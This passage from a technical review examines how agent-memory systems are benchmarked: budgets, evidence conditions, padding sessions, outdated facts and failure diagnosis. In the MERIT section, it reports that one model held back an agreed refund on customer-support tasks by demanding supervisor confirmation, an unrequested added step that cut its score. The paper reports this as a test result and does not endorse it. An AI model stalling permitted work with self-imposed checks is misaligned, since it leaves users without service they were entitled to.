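| Theoria | 6.82 | 29,000 | 7.19 | 41,000 |
| Hindsight | 6.81 | 19,000 | 6.53 | 19,000 |
| Cognee | 6.20 | 282,000 | 5.28 | 37,000 |
| Mem0 | 5.65 | 6,000 | 6.97 | 32,000 |

Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep, drops from first place to last. Mem0 rises from last to third, because its default settings had returned very little. The differences between plain search, Mem0 and Theoria (the researchers' own system) are too small to rank them. The 95% interval for plain search's score relative to Theoria's runs from about half a point below to about half a point above.

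Sheverev and colleagues conclude that Graphiti's lead was entirely due to the volume of text. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they changed two things at once. Graphiti had stored each paper as one very large item, so to meet the budget they switched off the original text and left only short extracted facts. Graphiti's score could have dropped because it had less text, because it lost the original wording, or both. A fairer test would have split the papers into smaller items first, which is how Graphiti is meant to work. On a second set of papers, the facts-only version did much better, scoring 7.87 against 8.02 for plain search, so its last place on the first set doesn't generalize.

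The table also shows why a report should state how much text each system returned. With the 30,000 target, the amount ranged from 19,000 characters for Hindsight, whose server has its own cap, to 59,000 for Graphiti.

### How much text fits in the prompt

A budget can also limit the whole prompt. *BUDGETBENCH* (Rao and Jaggi, 2026) does this for small models on local computers, where long prompts are slow and use a lot of memory. Its harness passes the conversation and a token limit to a memory strategy, which returns a shorter conversation. The harness then counts the tokens itself and rejects any prompt over the limit. The standard limits are 2,048, 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. The published results include the share of prompts rejected.

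Their largest study used all 500 LongMemEval questions, with GPT-4o mini answering and GPT-4o judging.

| Strategy | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the newest text | 38.0% | 57.0% | 65.0% |
| Plain search | 64.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Full history, accepted prompts only | 97.9% | 88.5% | 73.4% |
| Full history, rejections counted as wrong | 9.4% | 27.8% | 61.2% |

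Searching beats keeping the newest text by almost 27 points with a budget of 2,000 tokens, but by less than four points with 8,000. A paper that tested only one of these budgets could present search as essential or as a minor improvement, depending on which one it chose.

The full history appears to do very well at 2,000 tokens, but the harness accepted only 48 of the 500 prompts, and those were the shortest and probably the easiest. Rao and Jaggi warn against comparing these scores with the others. The last row of the table counts every rejected prompt as a wrong answer, which puts the full history last at every limit. Without the number of rejected prompts, a reader can't tell whether a percentage covers all the prompts or only those the harness accepted.

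The histories in this study contained little besides the evidence, so the results don't show how well the strategies would work with a lot of irrelevant conversation. A limit per prompt also doesn't cap the total. An agent can stay under 4,000 tokens in every prompt and still use nearly 100,000 by sending 25 prompts.

A report should say which tokenizer it used to count tokens, because each family of models splits text differently. In an early test, Rao and Jaggi ran a Qwen model but counted tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer, and they recorded no budget violations for the strategy that keeps the newest text. When they recounted with Qwen's tokenizer, 53 of the 89 prompts at the 8,000-token limit were too long. They now treat those early figures as exploratory, and their harness records which tokenizer it used.

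### Money and time

A budget stated in money covers all of a system's costs. Liu and colleagues add the price of all tokens to the price of all tool calls, so a system can't look cheaper just because it searches less but uses more tokens. However, prices and discounts change.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, compared Mem0 with a model that reads the full history, using LongMemEval histories of about 100,000 tokens. Their cost formulas for N questions about the same history are simple:

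Full history = cost of the first question + (N − 1) × cost of each later question

Memory = cost of building the memory + N × cost of each question

Sending the full history costs 2.65 cents for the first question and about 0.36 cents for each later one, because providers give a 90% discount on text they have recently processed. Building the memory costs about 4.4 cents, and each question then adds 0.13 cents. The memory system's total cost is lower from the tenth question on. Without the discount it would be lower from the second, so whether memory saves money depends mostly on the discount. LongMemEval has only one question per history, so the memory system costs more there.

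It was also much less accurate, with 49.0% of answers correct compared with 82.4% for the full history. A cost figure means little without the accuracy. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) reports both for the whole of LoCoMo. Its own system scored 88.96% for $229.73 and Mem0 scored 80.32% for $6.75, so a gain of under nine points cost 34 times as much. The discount for repeated text would reduce the $229.73 to $96.33, so a report also has to say whether its costs include that discount.

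Users notice how long a system takes, and *Agent Memory* (2026) found that the time per question varied by a factor of about a hundred between memory systems on identical hardware. But times are hard to reproduce. Rao and Jaggi sent identical prompts to a hosted model under two different labels, and one set took about 16 seconds longer than the other. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), which plots accuracy against response time, found that response time also depended heavily on how much reasoning the model controlling the memory was set to do.

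A reader also can't work out how long a system takes from the number of tokens it uses. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) explains that HippoRAG is slow largely because its code runs calls one after another when they could run at the same time. AMA-Agent, another memory system, is slow because each call depends on the result of the one before. Better engineering would fix most of HippoRAG's delay but not AMA-Agent's. The paper recommends reporting the number of model calls per question along with the time.

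### The cost of building the memory

Most of these budgets count only what a system uses after the question arrives, but some systems do a lot of processing before then. Sheverev and colleagues tested systems on a second collection, of 252 papers. With keyword search added and about 50,000 characters per question, Mem0, plain search and Theoria scored 9.24, 9.22 and 9.21. The scores alone don't show that Theoria needed about $30 and ten hours to process the papers, while plain search needed about a minute and a half.

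*From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) counts the tokens and model calls that four systems, all using the same model, needed to build their memories of LoCoMo. Its own system, CogMem, used 1.58 million tokens, Mem0 used 1.80 million and MemoryOS used 2.99 million. The comparison leaves out LightMem, which does part of the work with a separate compression model, because counting only the main model's tokens would have understated LightMem's computation.

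*Harness the Memory* (2026) has a good format for reporting budgets. It lists tokens and model calls separately for writing, reading and maintaining memories. *MEME* (2026) similarly separates storing, retrieving and answering. Separate figures are more useful than a total because readers can divide the tokens and calls used to build the memory by the number of questions they expect to ask.

### Is a call budget fair?

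The most serious complaint about counting calls is that it favours systems that do a lot of work within a single call. One HippoRAG call searches the system's whole graph, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their budget doesn't include such work. Other systems make extra language-model calls internally. *Synthius-Mem* lists up to 13 per query for A-MEM and an average of 4.9 for MemoryOS, although these figures come from a competitor that compiled them from other papers. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) found that systems that call a language model during a search generally take much longer to return results.

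The budget is also easy to game. A developer could wrap LiCoMemory's whole search loop in a single call. With Qwen3-8B, this would lower P90R from 5 to 1 and raise Pass@2 from 52.20% to as much as 63.10% without changing the work done.

Shao and colleagues reply that Pass@B measures how well an agent manages the searches it controls. That is reasonable to measure, and only a count of the agent's own calls can do it. But because that count leaves out hidden calls and tokens, Pass@B does not measure efficiency and should not be used to argue that HippoRAG is more efficient than LiCoMemory. A report that makes that argument also needs to list those hidden calls and tokens, as *Harness the Memory* does.

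Another complaint is that any single budget is arbitrary. There is no reason to allow two calls but not three, and a developer who already has the results can pick whichever number suits the product. The best answer is to publish the score at several budgets. When the budget applies to finished runs, this requires no new runs, because Pass@1, Pass@2 and so on can be computed from the same logs. Budgets on text or prompt length do require new runs, but Rao and Jaggi's 500-question study cost only about five dollars.

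Shao and colleagues draw such curves for budgets of up to six calls, and each curve is more informative than any single point on it. With MemOS-Tree and 400 irrelevant sessions, raising the budget from two calls to six adds 0.2 points for Qwen3-8B, nothing for Qwen3-32B and 11.2 points for Qwen3-235B. The two smaller models score under 3% at every budget, so more searches would not fix their poor results. Where two systems' curves cross, as HippoRAG's and LiCoMemory's do somewhere above three calls, researchers can report the crossing and let readers choose a system based on how long their users will wait. If researchers still need a headline figure, they should choose its budget before they see the results.

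Finally, reports should always give plain accuracy beside Pass@B, because a tight budget can make a slow but moderately accurate system look useless. On LoCoMo with no irrelevant sessions added, Qwen3-8B with LiCoMemory answers 41.5% of questions correctly, but only 7.1% within two calls.

Publishing a curve doesn't fully solve this problem if all its points come from the same unrestricted runs. The step-limit reruns suggest that Qwen3-8B would have scored several points higher at two calls if the harness had stopped it there, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that warning it about the limit might have helped further. To support a claim about what a system can do within two calls, researchers have to run it with a two-call limit and tell the agent about that limit.

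## What should a report say about the evidence the agent could reach?

A report has to state what material the agent could reach (the evidence condition), because changing that material can reverse a ranking even when the budget stays the same. Shao and colleagues found that, with Qwen3-32B and a budget of two memory calls, HippoRAG beats LiCoMemory by four points when the history contains only the evidence sessions, but LiCoMemory beats HippoRAG by 15 points when 400 irrelevant sessions are added.

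### Five conditions

A tester could ask how much food Biscuit the terrier should get each day under any of these conditions:

- No memory: the agent receives the question and nothing else, so a right answer comes from general knowledge or luck.
- Evidence only: the agent receives just the February and May conversations. A wrong answer means that the model misread them or that the question is faulty.
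- Full history in context: the model receives every conversation, including the one about shortbread, and has to find the ration itself.
- Evidence among irrelevant sessions: the memory system stores every conversation, and the agent has to search for the two that matter.
- Evidence mixed with duplicates, outdated facts or contradictions: the history also contains, say, three more mentions of the old ration, or a kennel form that gives 180 grams.

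A score under one condition is hard to interpret alone. Most of the information is in the difference between two conditions.

| Compare | With | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Evidence only | Whether the question needs the history, and whether the model can answer once it has the facts |
| Evidence only | Full history in context | How much accuracy the model loses by reading through irrelevant text |
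| Full history in context | Memory search over the same history | What the memory system adds or loses |
| Memory search over the evidence only | Memory search over the evidence and irrelevant sessions | How well the system copes with a longer history |
| Evidence plus an unrelated statement | Evidence plus an outdated version of the fact | Whether the model uses the current fact |

Everything else has to stay the same within a pair, including the model and the prompt.

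Wu and colleagues' results illustrate the second comparison in the table. When the models received only the evidence sessions from LongMemEval, Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.4% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.0%. When they received the full history of about 115,000 tokens, the 70B model scored 33.4% and the 8B model 45.4%. When the researchers told both models to take notes on each item before answering, the 70B model's lead with the evidence alone grew to almost 14 points, but it still trailed by more than 13 points with the full history. A reader who saw results for only one of these conditions would choose the wrong model for the other.

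An "evidence only" condition can still include outdated facts. For LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, the evidence sessions include both the old fact and the new one, as they do for Biscuit. A report should therefore say how many of its questions have an outdated answer in their evidence.

### Can the agent answer without the memory?

*DolphinBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, requires that an agent be able to pass each test with perfect memory but not without it.

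The same comparison helps diagnose a single failure. *Magnolia* (2026), which describes an agent for computational chemistry, replayed four project tasks with the memory off, with it on, and with the decisive facts pasted into the prompt. If the agent fails with the memory off but passes with the pasted facts, it lacked knowledge of the project rather than the ability to reason. Four tasks from one project are too few to support a general score, but the method works on any number of tasks.

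Many questions break the *DolphinBench* rule. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu et al., 2026) used 100 questions from MemoryAgentBench, which includes pairs of contradictory facts. Many of its facts are deliberately false, and the agent has to answer from the history even when it contradicts the real world. With no history, Qwen2.5-7B answered 19 of the 100 questions correctly. All 19 were among the 26 questions whose facts never changed, and many of those facts are true. The model scored zero on the other 74, where a newer statement replaces an older one.

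With the full history in its context, Qwen2.5-7B answered 37 questions correctly. The no-memory run showed that it could answer about half of those without the history, so a reader who saw only the full-history result might wrongly credit all 37 to the history. Another run supplied only the statement containing the answer and scored 97%, but it used a different prompt, so the 60-point gap between it and the full-history run doesn't cleanly measure how much accuracy the model lost by having to read the full history.

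*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) went further with MERIT, a benchmark whose tasks an agent should not be able to solve without the remembered fact. The agent works through short series of four to six episodes in customer support, IT operations or personal assistance. In one episode, a customer might agree a partial refund with the agent but tell it not to pay yet. In a later episode, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount, and the agent has to issue it by calling the right tool.

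An automatic check confirms that the amount appears neither in the later episode's inputs nor in the database the agent starts with. Each amount is also unique within its series, so the agent can't get the right number from another task. Early runs still had a leak because some agents paid the refund as soon as the customer mentioned it. The database then already contained the refund when the later episode began, and the agent got credit for doing nothing. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the agent completes the task during that episode.

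With no memory, GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on the dependent tasks in all nine combinations of domain and difficulty. It solved 83% to 100% of the tasks that needed no earlier fact, so the zeros came from missing information, not an inability to use the tools. Two more models scored between 0% and 5% on the hardest tasks without memory. On the easiest dependent tasks, every type of memory raised success by at least 55 points.

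### The full history as a control

MERIT also has a full-replay condition, in which the agent receives the transcripts of all earlier episodes. On tasks where a fact had changed, all three main models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored 100% with full replay. Any failure with a memory system on those tasks therefore comes from what the system stored, what it returned or how it presented the facts.

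Mishra and Mishra then tried Claude Opus 4.8 on the customer-support tasks, and it scored only 75% with full replay. In the transcripts, the model quoted the agreed amount, noted that only the customer's own claims supported it, and asked for a supervisor's confirmation before paying, so it had not forgotten anything. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored 75% on these tasks with a search-based memory, but 100% with full replay. The same score therefore reflects Opus's caution about refunds in the first case and a weakness in the memory in the second. Each 75% comes from a single test of 50 episodes, so the percentages are rough.

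An agent can sometimes do better with a memory store than with its full history replayed in context. On customer-support tasks that required several facts at once, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on 60% with full replay and 80% with a store of extracted facts. A report should therefore describe full replay as a control, not as an upper limit on what memory can achieve.

The no-memory run also provides the baseline for cost. Mishra and Mishra measure how much extra success each extra dollar buys:

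Gain per dollar = (success with memory − success without memory) ÷ (cost with memory − cost without memory)

On the easiest customer-support tasks, an episode cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with the fact store and $0.00126 with full replay. In each domain, the most economical memory gained 2.7 to 3.9 times as much per dollar as full replay. This result would hold if all prices rose together, but a large discount for repeated text would help full replay more than the other designs. The researchers therefore go too far when they say that full replay would never be the most economical option, whatever the prices. Even full replay cost less than a tenth of a cent per extra success, so cost is hardly a reason to avoid it with histories this short.

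### Adding irrelevant sessions

MERIT's histories are too short to show what happens when a user has been talking to an assistant for a year. To study that, Shao and colleagues use evidence-preserving growth, a construction they take from LongMemEval. For a question q and a history size s, the history is

H(q, s) = E(q) ∪ I(q, s)

The set of evidence sessions, E(q), is the same at every size. Only the set of irrelevant sessions, I(q, s), grows. Because the evidence and the reference answer never change, a falling score can't be due to missing evidence or a harder question.

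The researchers tested histories with 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 irrelevant sessions, which average about 4,200, 268,000, 523,000, 757,000 and 1.03 million tokens respectively. The results below are for Pass@2 (correct within two memory calls).

| Agent | Memory system | Evidence only | With 400 irrelevant sessions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HippoRAG | 78.2% | 58.2% | −20.0 |
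| Qwen3-8B | LiCoMemory | 53.5% | 52.2% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | HippoRAG | 82.6% | 63.5% | −19.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | LiCoMemory | 78.6% | 78.5% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | HippoRAG | 84.8% | 68.8% | −16.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | LiCoMemory | 81.4% | 80.1% | −1.3 |

When the history contains only evidence, HippoRAG scores higher than LiCoMemory with all three models, so testing only this condition would favor HippoRAG. But HippoRAG does worse on long histories, and still loses 16 points with a larger model, Qwen3-235B. LiCoMemory's score barely changes. Other systems lose far more. MemOS-Tree, for example, falls from 68.4% to 26.6% with Qwen3-235B.

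HippoRAG probably performs poorly because it searches once and returns 12 items however long the history is, so the evidence is more likely to be left out as the number of sessions grows. But Shao and colleagues did not check whether the evidence was among the returned items, so some of the loss could come from the model misreading them.

The paper also doesn't make clear which questions the researchers used. Each result for HippoRAG and LiCoMemory covers 2,000 queries, with one run per query, but LongMemEval has only 500 questions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Each question may appear four times with different irrelevant sessions. If so, the runs aren't fully independent, and if the researchers treated every query as a separate task, the 95% confidence intervals, now about two points either side, could be up to twice as wide. HippoRAG's losses would still be clear with intervals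 that wide, but its six-point lead over LiCoMemory with Qwen3-8B at 400 irrelevant sessions would be less certain.

Shao and colleagues report an average of 1.225 evidence sessions per query, so if every query has at least one, at most 23% can have more than one. Wu and colleagues write that most LongMemEval questions need evidence from more than one session. The evidence for the 2,000 queries therefore also seems easier to find than the evidence for the benchmark as a whole, and the losses on the full set could be larger.

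### Why a flat curve can still be a failure

Shao and colleagues summarise each curve by its breakdown onset, the number of irrelevant sessions at the first tested history size where Pass@B falls below a stated target. They set the target at 70%. If the score never falls below it, they report the onset as "more than 400", since 400 is the largest size they tested.

| Agent | HippoRAG | LiCoMemory |
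|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | more than 400 |
| Qwen3-235B | 300 | more than 400 |

A report needs to give the scores themselves as well as the change, because a system that starts with a low score has little room to fall. With Qwen3-8B, LiCoMemory's score drops only from 53.5% to 52.2% as the history grows by a million tokens, but its onset is 0 because it misses the 70% target even with no irrelevant sessions. HippoRAG loses 20 points with the same model and still finishes at 58.2%, above LiCoMemory's best score. An agent running on Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.9% with the evidence alone and 4.7% with 300 irrelevant sessions.

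Breakdown onset depends heavily on the target. Raising the target from 70% to 80% would move LiCoMemory with Qwen3-32B from the best possible onset to the worst, because it starts at 78.6%. A target of 70% is reasonable but has no special justification, so researchers should fix the target in advance, as they should with a budget.

The spacing of the tested sizes matters too. An onset of 100 means only that HippoRAG stopped meeting the target somewhere between 0 and 100 irrelevant sessions, a range over which the history grew more than sixtyfold. LongMemEval-S has about 50 sessions, which is inside that range, so the results don't show whether HippoRAG with the two smaller models would meet the target there. Tests at 25 and 50 sessions would have been more informative than the one at 300, at least for those models.

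Onset also doesn't account for the margin of error. HippoRAG with Qwen3-235B has an onset of 300, but its score at 400 is 68.8%, plus or minus two points. The true score could be just above 70%, so the onset could be later than 300, or the score might never fall below the target in this range. Reporting the full curve with its intervals avoids this problem and takes little more space.

### Outdated facts

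Irrelevant sessions make the evidence harder to find, but an outdated fact can mislead the model even after the search has found the current one. Poikarayil and colleagues tested this by giving the model four short statements for each of the 74 questions with a changed fact. One version contained the current fact and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated fact. They told the model in the prompt that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced older ones.

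| Model | Current fact and three unrelated statements | Current fact, outdated fact and two unrelated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

One statement lowered the smaller model's score by 55 points and the larger model's by 12. In all 50 cases where the answer changed from right to wrong, the model gave the outdated fact. Both versions were almost the same length and always included the current fact, so every case would have received full marks on a measure of retrieval.

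The perfect scores in the first column partly reflect the prompt, which Poikarayil and colleagues developed on the same questions after an earlier prompt encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. With the earlier prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.7% with unrelated statements and 12.2% with the outdated fact. These scores are very different from those with the later prompt, but the gap is still 40 points, so the harm doesn't depend on one choice of wording.

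A more serious objection is that the outdated facts are usually true in the real world and the current ones are absurd. One history gives the capital of France as Paris, then changes it to Harare. A model that answers "Paris" may be falling back on what it learned in training, with the outdated statement only prompting it to do so. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations. Biscuit's ration isn't in any model's training data, so the effect there might be smaller.

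MERIT suggests the problem would not disappear. Its facts, such as refund amounts and addresses, have no familiar real-world answer to fall back on. In 55 episodes where a fact had changed and the agent relied on search, the retrieved text contained the current value, but GPT-4.1 mini acted on it in only 30. The true number is probably a little higher, because Mishra and Mishra's automatic check misses some cases where the agent used the value in a different format. Their transcripts show the old and new values side by side with nothing to indicate which was current.

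The type of memory made a large difference on these tasks. Across the three models and three domains, search over stored episodes succeeded 30% to 95% of the time. A summary that a language model rewrote after every episode succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, probably because each rewrite dropped the old value. In the tests with GPT-4.1 mini, adding search to the fact store made results worse because the search brought back values that the store had replaced.

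Mishra and Mishra also deliberately inserted bad records into the memory. When 30% of the records were outdated, the hybrid lost 25 points on customer-support tasks, the only loss too large to attribute to chance. Contradictory and distracting records had small effects that could easily be noise. The evidence on outdated facts is therefore much stronger than the evidence on contradictions in general. The effect of duplicates is still mostly guesswork. Repeating the current fact should make it easier to find, but six mentions of Biscuit's old ration could push the single mention of the new one out of the top results.

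### When more text makes things worse

Retrieving more text raised Zep's score on LoCoMo by 10 points, but it hurt performance in tests by Poikarayil and colleagues. They ran a keyword search over a history of 455 statements and varied how much text Qwen2.5-7B received.

| Retrieved text | All 100 questions | 74 questions with an outdated fact | 26 questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
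| 128 tokens | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 tokens | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 tokens | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

The retrieved text always contained both the current fact and the outdated one, even at 64 tokens, so the model never lacked the evidence. The decline therefore comes from the additional statements, which seem to make it harder for the model to choose between the two versions.

The researchers repeated the test on a history of 2,310 statements, where accuracy fell from 69% at 64 tokens to 58% at 512. Both scores are higher than any on the shorter history, even though the longer one has five times as many statements. Part of the reason is that fewer of its questions have an outdated fact (63 instead of 74). The questions also differ in other ways. Describing these two tests only by the length of the history would falsely suggest that a longer history makes the task easier.

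These results show that a report should state how many questions had an outdated version of the fact within the agent's reach, and how often the search returned both versions. They come from one small model, keyword search and artificial one-line facts, so they don't show that less text is generally better.

### What the labels can miss

All of these comparisons rely on the benchmark's labels of what is evidence and what is irrelevant, and the labels are sometimes wrong. *Cleaned Version of LongMemEval* removes ambiguous questions and repairs the evidence-only histories so that each question can be fully answered from them. Some of the original histories evidently lacked part of the evidence. An agent that fails on such a question appears to read poorly, even though it never had all the facts. If the missing evidence is in a session labelled irrelevant, a longer history that includes that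 session could improve the score.

Irrelevant sessions added as padding can also conflict with the reference answer. One LongMemEval question asks how many days the user took social media breaks in total, and the reference answer is 17. If a padding session mentions another week offline, an agent that finds it and correctly answers 24 is marked wrong. Wu and colleagues chose the padding to avoid such conflicts, but some sessions still interfered with the answers, so they released cleaned histories in September 2025. Scores from before and after the release may not be comparable, so a report should name the dataset version.

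Testers can check for hints by removing the evidence sessions and keeping the irrelevant ones. If the agent does better than it does with no memory, some of the "irrelevant" sessions contain hints. This check requires one extra run per question. Shao and colleagues' ladder doesn't include it, and their entry for the evidence condition on the reporting card reads only "evidence-preserving: annotated evidence sessions fixed". A fuller entry would add where the irrelevant sessions came from, which version of the labels the researchers used and whether anyone had checked those labels.

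The last limitation, which better labels would not remove, is that real histories change in meaning as they grow. Over a year of conversations, the vet might change Biscuit's ration three times, and the user might switch to a different food. Each change would make a previously correct answer wrong. Evidence-preserving growth excludes such changes because the reference answer has to stay the same at every size. Shao and colleagues accept this restriction so that they can measure one thing at a time, and they explicitly exclude outdated and contradictory memories from their claims. LiCoMemory's flat curve with the larger models is good evidence that it can still find an old fact among 400 unrelated conversations, but it doesn't show whether the system would detect that one of those conversations had replaced the fact.

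## What should a report say about how systems fail?

In Shao and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-32B and 400 irrelevant sessions, the agent answers 2.8% of questions correctly within two memory calls when it uses MemOS-text and 2.4% when it uses MemOS-Tree, a difference of two questions out of 500. But most MemOS-text runs (69.0%) take more than two calls, while most MemOS-Tree runs (93.2%) stop within two calls and give a wrong answer. A developer would probably need a different repair for each system, but couldn't tell that from the scores alone.

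### Wrong in time, or too many calls

The "failure regime" field on the card records this difference. Pass@B counts the runs that are right within the budget. The other runs fall into two groups, where R is again the number of memory calls and C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Wrong within budget = share of runs with C = 0 and R ≤ B

Over budget = share of runs with R > B

Pass@B and these two shares add up to 100%. For LiCoMemory with Qwen3-8B, 400 irrelevant sessions and a budget of two calls, the three shares are 52.2%, 9.2% and 38.6%.

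The over-budget share includes correct answers that came too late. The judge marked those runs too, so the same logs can separate them:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls or fewer | 52.2% | 9.2% |
| More than two calls | 10.9% | 27.7% |

More than a quarter of the over-budget runs ended in a right answer. The table also shows that the agent gave a wrong answer in 36.9% of runs. Three quarters of those runs were over budget, so "wrong within budget" understates how often the agent is wrong. A report should therefore give all four numbers.

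The next table shows the split for all six memory systems, again with 400 irrelevant sessions and a budget of two calls. Each cell gives the share wrong within budget, then the share over budget.

| Memory system | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 54.5% / 0.0% | 42.0% / 0.0% | 27.5% / 3.0% |
| MemOS-text | 97.2% / 0.4% | 28.2% / 69.0% | 6.2% / 79.6% |
| Mem0 | 85.6% / 1.4% | 9.4% / 83.6% | 4.0% / 79.2% |
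| MemOS-Tree | 68.2% / 30.2% | 93.2% / 4.4% | 16.0% / 57.4% |
| HippoRAG | 41.8% / 0.0% | 36.5% / 0.0% | 31.2% / 0.0% |
| LiCoMemory | 9.2% / 38.6% | 5.8% / 15.7% | 17.9% / 2.0% |

How a system fails depends heavily on the model that uses it. With Mem0, Qwen3-8B usually gives a wrong answer within the limit, while Qwen3-32B usually keeps searching past it. Pass@2 falls from 13.0% to 7.0% with the larger model, but the score alone doesn't show that the two models fail in different ways.

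If many answers within the budget are wrong, the search results or the model's reading of them may need improvement. If many runs go over budget, the system may need better queries, a clearer rule for when to stop, or a larger budget. A larger budget helps only if the longer runs end in right answers, and often they don't. With MemOS-Tree and Qwen3-235B, 57.4% of runs go over budget, yet allowing six calls adds only 11.2 points.

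Stopping sooner doesn't always improve results. With LiCoMemory, the over-budget share falls from 15.7% for Qwen3-32B to 2.0% for Qwen3-235B, but the share wrong within budget rises from 5.8% to 17.9%. The larger model uses fewer calls, but with five calls allowed it scores about the same as the smaller one (80.9% compared with 81.5%).

Separating failures by whether the run stayed within budget does not prove what caused them. Shao and colleagues warn that a wrong answer within the budget may come from poor ranking, badly formatted search results, a reading error, an ambiguous question or a mistake by the judge. An over-budget run is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may have searched again after finding nothing or kept checking evidence it had already found. A search that misses the evidence can therefore produce either kind of failure, depending on whether the agent stops or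 searches again. This may partly explain what happened with Mem0.

Even a harness setting can change the main type of failure. In the step-limit reruns of LiCoMemory with Qwen3-8B, raising the limit cut the share of runs that stayed within budget but gave a wrong answer from 38.48% to 9.55%, because many runs went over budget instead. A report should therefore give the step limit alongside the failure split.

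### Where the fact was lost

Developers usually want to know which of four main steps failed. The question about Biscuit the terrier's ration raised three possibilities: the agent never stored the fact, stored it but didn't retrieve it, or retrieved it but didn't use it. Agents in MERIT often ignored correct values they had retrieved. The fourth possibility is that the agent doesn't retain a correction. For example, the user tells it in July that the ration is now 150 grams, but in August it says 200 again.

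Evaluators have to look inside the store to tell whether the system never stored a fact or the search missed it. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, a woman called Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the system retrieved a note that she writes "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe". The store still contained enough to recover the condition, although the note alone suggests that the system lost it when summarising the conversation.

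In *MemAudit*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned this check into a routine. They gave each of 50 simulated users 31 hidden facts and had assistants help the users with ordinary tasks. They then tried to reconstruct every fact twice, once from the whole memory store and once from the five items the system's search returned. If a fact can be recovered only from the whole store, the search failed. Average recovery from the whole store was about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and recovery from the search results was lower. For each poorly recovered fact, they also checked whether the user had ever revealed it, since a memory system can't store a fact that nobody mentioned.

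Reports can easily overcount failures as "retrieved but not used". *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences and facts such as allergies. For each one, it used a direct question ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and a separate request that depended on the answer, such as planning a spring picnic. Even the best systems acted on no more than two thirds of what they could recall. For a model with the whole history in its context, this gap is a real failure to use a known fact.

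When a system that searches its memory fails to use a stored fact, the cause may be retrieval, because a request about a picnic leads to a different search from a question about allergies. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), most systems recalled a fact almost perfectly when asked for it. When a request only implied that the fact mattered, the fact reached the model's context in 0.8% to 12.0% of runs. One system recalled a tree-nut allergy when asked, then recommended macarons. A tester who compared only the two answers would conclude that the model had ignored the allergy, although the model didn't have that information when it made the recommendation.

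Studies disagree about which fault is most common. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, combined three ways of storing LoCoMo conversations with three ways of searching them. Retrieval failures affected 11% to 46% of all questions, while failures to use retrieved evidence affected only 4% to 8%. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), by contrast, 61% to 62% of errors in Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

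Both could be right, since the tasks differ. Most LoCoMo questions are about facts, while *MemSyco-Bench* includes tasks in which a memory conflicts with other evidence or the model has to choose the valid memory. The strength of the system may matter too. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) reports that failures shift towards unused evidence as memory systems improve, although missed evidence still causes the most failures.

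But the definitions also differ. Yuan and colleagues count a fact the system never stored as a retrieval failure, so their result doesn't show that better search would fix most errors. Their categories also overlap. A retrieval failure means the search did not return enough to answer the question, and a failure of use means it returned at least one relevant memory. If a search for Biscuit's food returns only the February record, both definitions fit. An LLM judge assigned the labels, so the totals depend on how it handled such cases. A report that uses these categories needs to include their definitions.

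### Supplying the right evidence

A more reliable way to locate an error is an oracle test, in which the tester replaces one step with a perfect version and checks whether the answer improves. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran the same questions under three conditions:

- A₁: accuracy when the agent uses its own store and its own search.
- A₂: accuracy when a perfect search returns the relevant items from the agent's own store.
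- A₃: accuracy when the model receives the relevant passages from the original history.

The differences give an error for each step:

Retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

Storage error = A₃ − A₂

Use error = 1 − A₃

If a system scored 50%, 70% and 95% (invented figures), retrieval would account for 20 points of error, storage for 25 and use for 5. The perfect search also returns similar or outdated values and doesn't mark the correct one, so the model still has to choose.

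As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, these differences measure cause only approximately. Suppose the system never stored Biscuit's new ration and its search is also poor. The test counts this as a storage error, but fixing storage alone wouldn't produce the right answer. The method is still much better than guessing the cause from the final answer. For example, it helps explain why a stronger model did little to improve plain search over raw text. Most of the errors there were in retrieval, so the model never received the passage it needed.

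*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) applied the same idea to storage. It studied models that check whether a proposed memory follows from earlier conversations before the system saves it. In one case, the history mentioned that a woman hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, that she had supportive friends. The proposed memory said she was already building the academy with their support. When a checking model accepts such a memory, it may have lacked the right passages, or may have had them and judged badly.

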